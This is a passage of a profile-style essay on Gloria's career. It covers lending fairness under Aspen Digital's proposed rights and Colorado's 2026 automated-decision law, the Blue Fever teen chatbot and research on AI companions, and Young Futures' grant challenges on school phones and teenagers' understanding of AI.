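The right to be free of life-changing automated decisions is the most demanding for the lender, because a person would have to decide any loan that counted as life-changing. It is unclear whether a $6,000 loan would count. This woman needs the van to earn her living, while a retired dentist might borrow the same sum for a kitchen. The lender will treat the two alike if it judges only by the size of the loan. To consider the borrower's circumstances, it will have to ask more about her life, which is in tension with the right to minimal data collection.

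The text also doesn't define an automated decision. A lender could say that a human had decided even if its loan officer spent ten seconds on each case and approved whatever the software recommended. The hospital study gives some reason to worry about this, because doctors there had a say in who enrolled. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that enrolling people at random within each band of scores, at the hospital's actual rates, would have produced 18.3%, while choosing those with the worst predicted health in each band would have produced 26.9%. The doctors had corrected only a little of the bias, and a prejudiced loan officer could make more biased decisions than the software.

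"Inappropriate bias" is even harder to define, because researchers have several definitions of fairness that can conflict. Suppose 100 people apply for loans from each of two neighbourhoods, and 80 from one and 50 from the other would repay. A lender with perfect foresight approves exactly those 130 people. This meets one common definition of fairness, that everyone who would repay has the same chance of approval. It fails another, that groups should have equal approval rates, because the lender approves 80% of applicants from one neighbourhood and 50% from the other. To equalise the rates, it must refuse people who would repay or lend to people who won't. Kusner and Loftus add that the ability to repay may itself reflect discrimination, for example when employers are less willing to hire someone with a disability. Aspen's wording would let the lender choose among these definitions, so the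 lender would keep the power Gloria wrote about.

### The limits of individual rights

Aspen Digital called the list "neither comprehensive nor complete", acknowledged that research and advocacy on the subject went back decades, and published a form for comments. It also conceded, without explaining further in its post, that a framework of individual rights "comes with its own limitations", and invited people who wanted to rethink the model to get in touch.

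Gloria had already identified one of them in her thesis, where she objected to leaving so much of privacy to individual control. Most of the seven rights similarly depend on the affected person to act. The cleaner has to read the notice, spot the mistake, find her proof and send it in. The rights are meant for people short of time or money, but they are the least able to do this. A more basic limit is that no single patient, however well informed, could have discovered the hospital's bias, which appeared only when researchers compared thousands of patients. The right to influence audits and impact assessments comes closest to dealing with this, but "influence" could mean anything from having a seat on the panel to being able to email suggestions.

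Colorado's new law on automated decisions addresses some of the same questions as the Aspen paper, though the two have no known connection. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, replacing a 2024 act. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) quotes Robert Rodriguez, one of the bill's sponsors, calling the 2024 act "pretty aggressive".

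The law is more precise than Aspen's page about what it covers. The technology it covers includes software that produces scores and recommendations as well as predictions, according to the Colorado General Assembly's bill summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). RMAI, the debt-buying industry's trade association, explains in *Colorado Enacts Replacement for Artificial Intelligence Law* (2026) that the law applies when such software materially influences an important decision about a consumer, including a lending decision. A lender would therefore still be covered if a loan officer approved whatever the software recommended.

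Companies must notify the consumer, and Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules* (2026) lists further duties to explain individual decisions, allow corrections and provide "meaningful human review". These duties resemble Aspen's rights to information and correction. Aspen's wording would bar software from life-changing decisions, whereas Colorado lets software take part and gives the consumer access to human review.

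The two differ most on assessment. The National Law Review (2026) reports that the new law replaces the 2024 act's broad approach to risk assessment and algorithmic discrimination with a focus on notice and recourse for consumers. From January, a cleaner in Colorado should be able to learn why a lender refused her, correct the record of the old debt and have someone review her application. But her own file is unlikely to show whether the software is turning down too many people from her neighbourhood.

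## Work on youth technology at Blue Fever and Young Futures

Gloria still appeared as Aspen's director of artificial intelligence in October 2021. Her biographies don't give the date she left, and most of them go straight from Aspen to Blue Fever. According to a longer biography accompanying *Can "The AI" Support Teens' Mental Health?* (2023), an episode of the education podcast No Such Thing, she co-founded Slow Talk and was its chief science officer before joining Blue Fever. Slow Talk was a public benefit corporation, a business whose charter commits it to a social purpose, and was developing a platform to help employees connect with one another.

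The episode came out on 22 December 2023, and its notes already described Blue Fever as the place where she had "most recently served". The notes imply but don't state that she went to Slow Talk after Aspen. If so, she held both jobs within little more than two years.

She then became Director of Strategic Partnerships and Innovation at Young Futures, a non-profit that funds other non-profits working with teenagers. She had probably started by February 2025, when a Bluesky account in the name of Kristine, with that job title in its profile, was reposting the organisation's announcements. The latest evidence that she held the post is an undated biography that was still on the Foundation for Social Connection's website in June 2026. Web biographies are often out of date, so this is fair but not conclusive evidence that she was still at Young Futures in 2026. The foundation works on loneliness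 and isolation, and Gloria is vice chair of its board, or "Executive Vice Chair" according to Wellesley College.

### Blue Fever and AI companions

Blue Fever was a venture-backed company in Los Angeles. Its founders, Greta McAnany and Lauren Tracy, came from theatre and film, and their first idea was a video subscription for women in their twenties and thirties that picked films to suit the viewer's mood. In 2017 they promoted it by texting people suggestions based on what was happening in their lives. The most enthusiastic replies came from teenage girls, so the founders replaced the video service with one built around texting.

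In *Emotional Media*, published on Amazon's website, Desmazieres (2021) explained how Blue Fever worked. Amazon's Alexa Fund had backed the company. A girl texted #HeyBlue, and the chatbot, Blue, asked whether she was feeling good, bad, "meh" or something else. If she wrote that remote schooling made her lonely, Blue replied with sympathy and a short list of possible causes, such as having no friends or being rejected. When she picked one, Blue told her that even people who seem to have great lives feel lonely, and sent a video for her to rate with a thumbs up or down.

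The menus made a girl name what was wrong, which is a simple kind of reflection. If her problem wasn't listed, she could ask for more options. The menus also limited Blue's mistakes, since a program that chooses among prepared answers is unlikely to produce a very strange reply. The company later added machine learning so that Blue could understand phrases, and said it had built the system using more than 100 million interactions, some from outside sources.

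Gloria's biographies say she led the development of Blue Fever's "first chatbot", also named Blue, whose "big-sibling energy" helped users reflect on their mental and emotional needs. But *Blue Fever* (2020), published by Techstars, an accelerator that twice took the company through its training programme, already described Blue as an uplifting big sister in August 2020, when Gloria was at Aspen, so the claim can't be right as it stands. She may have led a later version that could converse more freely. The podcast notes mention only her work with the company's data.

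By then Blue Fever had moved from texting to an app. The texting service was popular but expensive to run, and McAnany thought paying for it with advertisements would erode users' trust. The girls had also been asking to talk to each other. In the app they could keep a diary, share entries anonymously and send one another "hugs", while Blue passed on entries from others in a similar situation. In October 2021 the company bought a social network for teenagers that also focused on self-care, according to socalTECH's *Blue Fever Acquires Trill Project* (2021).

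Blue steered users towards other teenagers, which partly answers the worry at Aspen's "Artificial Intimacy" roundtable that people would turn to machines instead of one another. But Blue Fever's App Store listing also recommended Blue for times when "you want to vent, but not burden anyone", and friends can't help with problems they never hear about.

Blue referred girls in a crisis to Crisis Text Line, a non-profit with trained counsellors. In the app, a filter was supposed to block bullying before anyone saw it, and Blue prompted users to avoid upsetting others by accident. Apple rated the app for ages 12 and over. These descriptions come from the company and its backers and don't include how often the filter or the crisis referrals failed. One reviewer, who was recovering from a bad period, complained that the relationships category contained posts by people in a very bad state. The listing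 also disclosed that the app might use data about users' activity to track them across other companies' apps and websites, but a 13-year-old was unlikely to scroll down far enough to read this.

The company offered testimonials and user numbers as evidence that Blue helped. More than 350,000 teenage girls had messaged Blue by March 2021, and the company said that 85% of users were still subscribed after a year. That figure would include girls who ignored Blue's texts but never cancelled them. To show a benefit, the company needed to compare its users' loneliness over time with that of similar girls who didn't have Blue, but it published no such comparison. The app's listing includes Apple's Vision headset among the compatible devices, so the app was probably still available in early 2024. It is unclear what happened to the company after that.

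Blue was an early example of a kind of AI that is now common. In 2025 Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews children's media, surveyed about 1,000 Americans aged 13 to 17. The Gibbons Institute's *AI Companions* reports that more than 70% had tried an AI companion, a chatbot used for friendship, emotional support or romance, and over half used one at least monthly. In a study of about 1,000 people early that year, 13% of those aged 12 to 21, and more than 20% of those over 17, had asked AI for mental health advice (Brown University, 2025). In a March 2026 poll, about 3 in 10 young adults used chatbots for mental health support, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps*. The polls covered different ages and asked different questions, so they can't show how fast use is growing.

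There is much less evidence about the effects. Some socially anxious or neurodivergent people say that a companion makes them less lonely for a while. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI found that people who had the most emotional conversations with ChatGPT were lonelier, but lonely people may simply be more drawn to it, according to Brookings' *What happens when AI chatbots replace real human connection*. That research wasn't specifically about teenagers. State legislators have acted anyway, after parents sued chatbot companies over the suicides of teenagers who had confided in their products. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to make clear that the companion is not human. California also requires companies to take steps against sexually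 explicit material for users they know are minors, and to remind those users every three hours to take a break. Blue Fever was already doing some of what these laws require in 2020, when it referred users to Crisis Text Line.

### Young Futures

Young Futures, which started in November 2023, raises money from foundations and companies and passes it on to small non-profits, rather than making products for teenagers. In 2025 it was legally a project of the New Venture Fund, a public charity, and its principal sponsors were Pivotal Ventures, the Susan Crown Exchange and The Goodness Web (Young Futures, 2025). Pivotal had also funded the Virtually Human Working Group at Aspen, so Gloria had worked with one of the main funders before. *Young Futures*, the Arthur M. Blank Family Foundation's interview with chief executive Katya Hancock, records a further $1 million grant in 2025.

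Before each funding round, staff shape its theme through a "listening tour" of surveys and focus groups with teenagers around the country. They then invite applications from non-profits that young people lead or help to design. The winners receive a grant and about five months of coaching at the Young Futures Academy in leadership, fundraising and telling the public about their work. For the first round, the Lonely Hearts Club, Young Futures chose ten winners from nearly 200 applicants to share $1 million.

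By late 2025 the organisation had funded 35 groups, and it planned to support 500 over five years with $50 million. That is an average of $100,000 per group, or less if some of the money goes on coaching or publicity. Hancock told the Blank foundation, "We know what we're doing is working", and described the results of bringing grantees together as resoundingly positive. The organisation said in its report for 2024 that it had reached more than 200,000 young people, but that total could include teenagers who attended a single school assembly as well as those who spent a year with a mentor.

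Gloria's biographies describe her job as "matchmaking", or finding organisations with similar aims and forming alliances with them. Young Futures depends on this because each round needs its own funders and people who know the subject. Its partner in the first round was the Foundation for Social Connection. Gloria now sits on the foundation's board, but it isn't clear whether she had joined either organisation by then or had any part in the partnership. The announcements of the later rounds quote Hancock and several funders but not Gloria, so the opinions in them about phones and AI are the organisation's and may not all be hers.

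### The Call Me Maybe Challenge

In March 2025 Young Futures offered $500,000 for ideas about phones in schools. Pinterest provided the first funding, with support from Pivotal and the Susan Crown Exchange. On the listening tour, 88% of the teenagers surveyed said their school had a phone policy, and on average they rated these policies 5.7 out of 10 for effectiveness. The announcement doesn't include the number surveyed.

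In her launch letter, Young Futures' *The Call Me Maybe Challenge*, Hancock argued that phone bans are hard to enforce and don't teach students to manage their phones once they get them back. She wanted students to help write the rules because they would then be more willing to follow them. This is plausible, but a student committee might also choose a popular rule that is easy to follow because it changes very little. The announcement claims that policies are more effective when students are involved, but it doesn't compare schools that involved them with schools that didn't. Pinterest makes its money from people looking at screens, so it had some interest in alternatives to a ban, though there is no sign that it influenced the choice of winners.

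Schools and non-profits had until early April to apply for one-year grants of $10,000 to $100,000. fundsforNGOs' *Call Me Maybe Challenge to Empower Teens and Educators* (2025) mentions a committee of three experienced educators and administrators, from New York, Texas and Hawai'i, who helped shape the call. Young Futures planned to interview finalists in late April and early May, name up to ten winners over the summer, and start its Academy in October.

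One recipient was Challenge Success, a non-profit that works with schools on students' well-being. It used the grant to offer three secondary schools free places in its programme. Its *Creating Change, Together* lists them as La Cañada High School and Legacy Magnet Academy in California and Sandia Preparatory School in New Mexico. Each school was to write a phone policy with its students during the 2025–26 school year and introduce it the following year, and the schools were to contribute to a toolkit for others. Challenge Success did not publish the size of its grant.

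Three schools that volunteered can show others how to write policies with students, but not whether those policies work better than ordinary ones. To test that, researchers would need to follow similar schools with each kind of policy and record outcomes, such as how often teachers have to confiscate a phone, as well as opinions.

### The round on AI

The next call, in October 2025, was closer to Gloria's field. Young Futures named it "Oops!… AI Did It Again" and asked for projects to help teenagers understand and question AI. Hancock told the Blank foundation that about half of the schools with AI policies simply tell students not to use it, while 70% to 80% of high school students use it at home, usually in secret. The students were also annoyed to see teachers using it for lesson plans and grading.

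This round was slower and more thorough than the one on phones. According to GrantExec's *Oops!…AI Did It Again Challenge*, applicants first sent a short letter, those who got through wrote a full proposal, and finalists had interviews in January. Young Futures planned to give up to ten organisations between $25,000 and $100,000 each. In March 2026 it instead awarded nearly $1.4 million to 16 of the more than 200 applicants, an average of about $87,000. Pinterest contributed again, as did the Omidyar Network and the Bezos Family Foundation.

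The winners included Code Girls United, Girl Security, Joy Education and NoSo, all in a category meant to get teenagers to build AI and think critically about it rather than use it passively. Young Futures had supported NoSo before. Another category covers relationships and mental health, including how AI affects teenagers' emotional well-being, which Blue Fever's figures did not show. The winners began their Academy at a retreat in Colorado in April 2026, and their grants run until March 2027.
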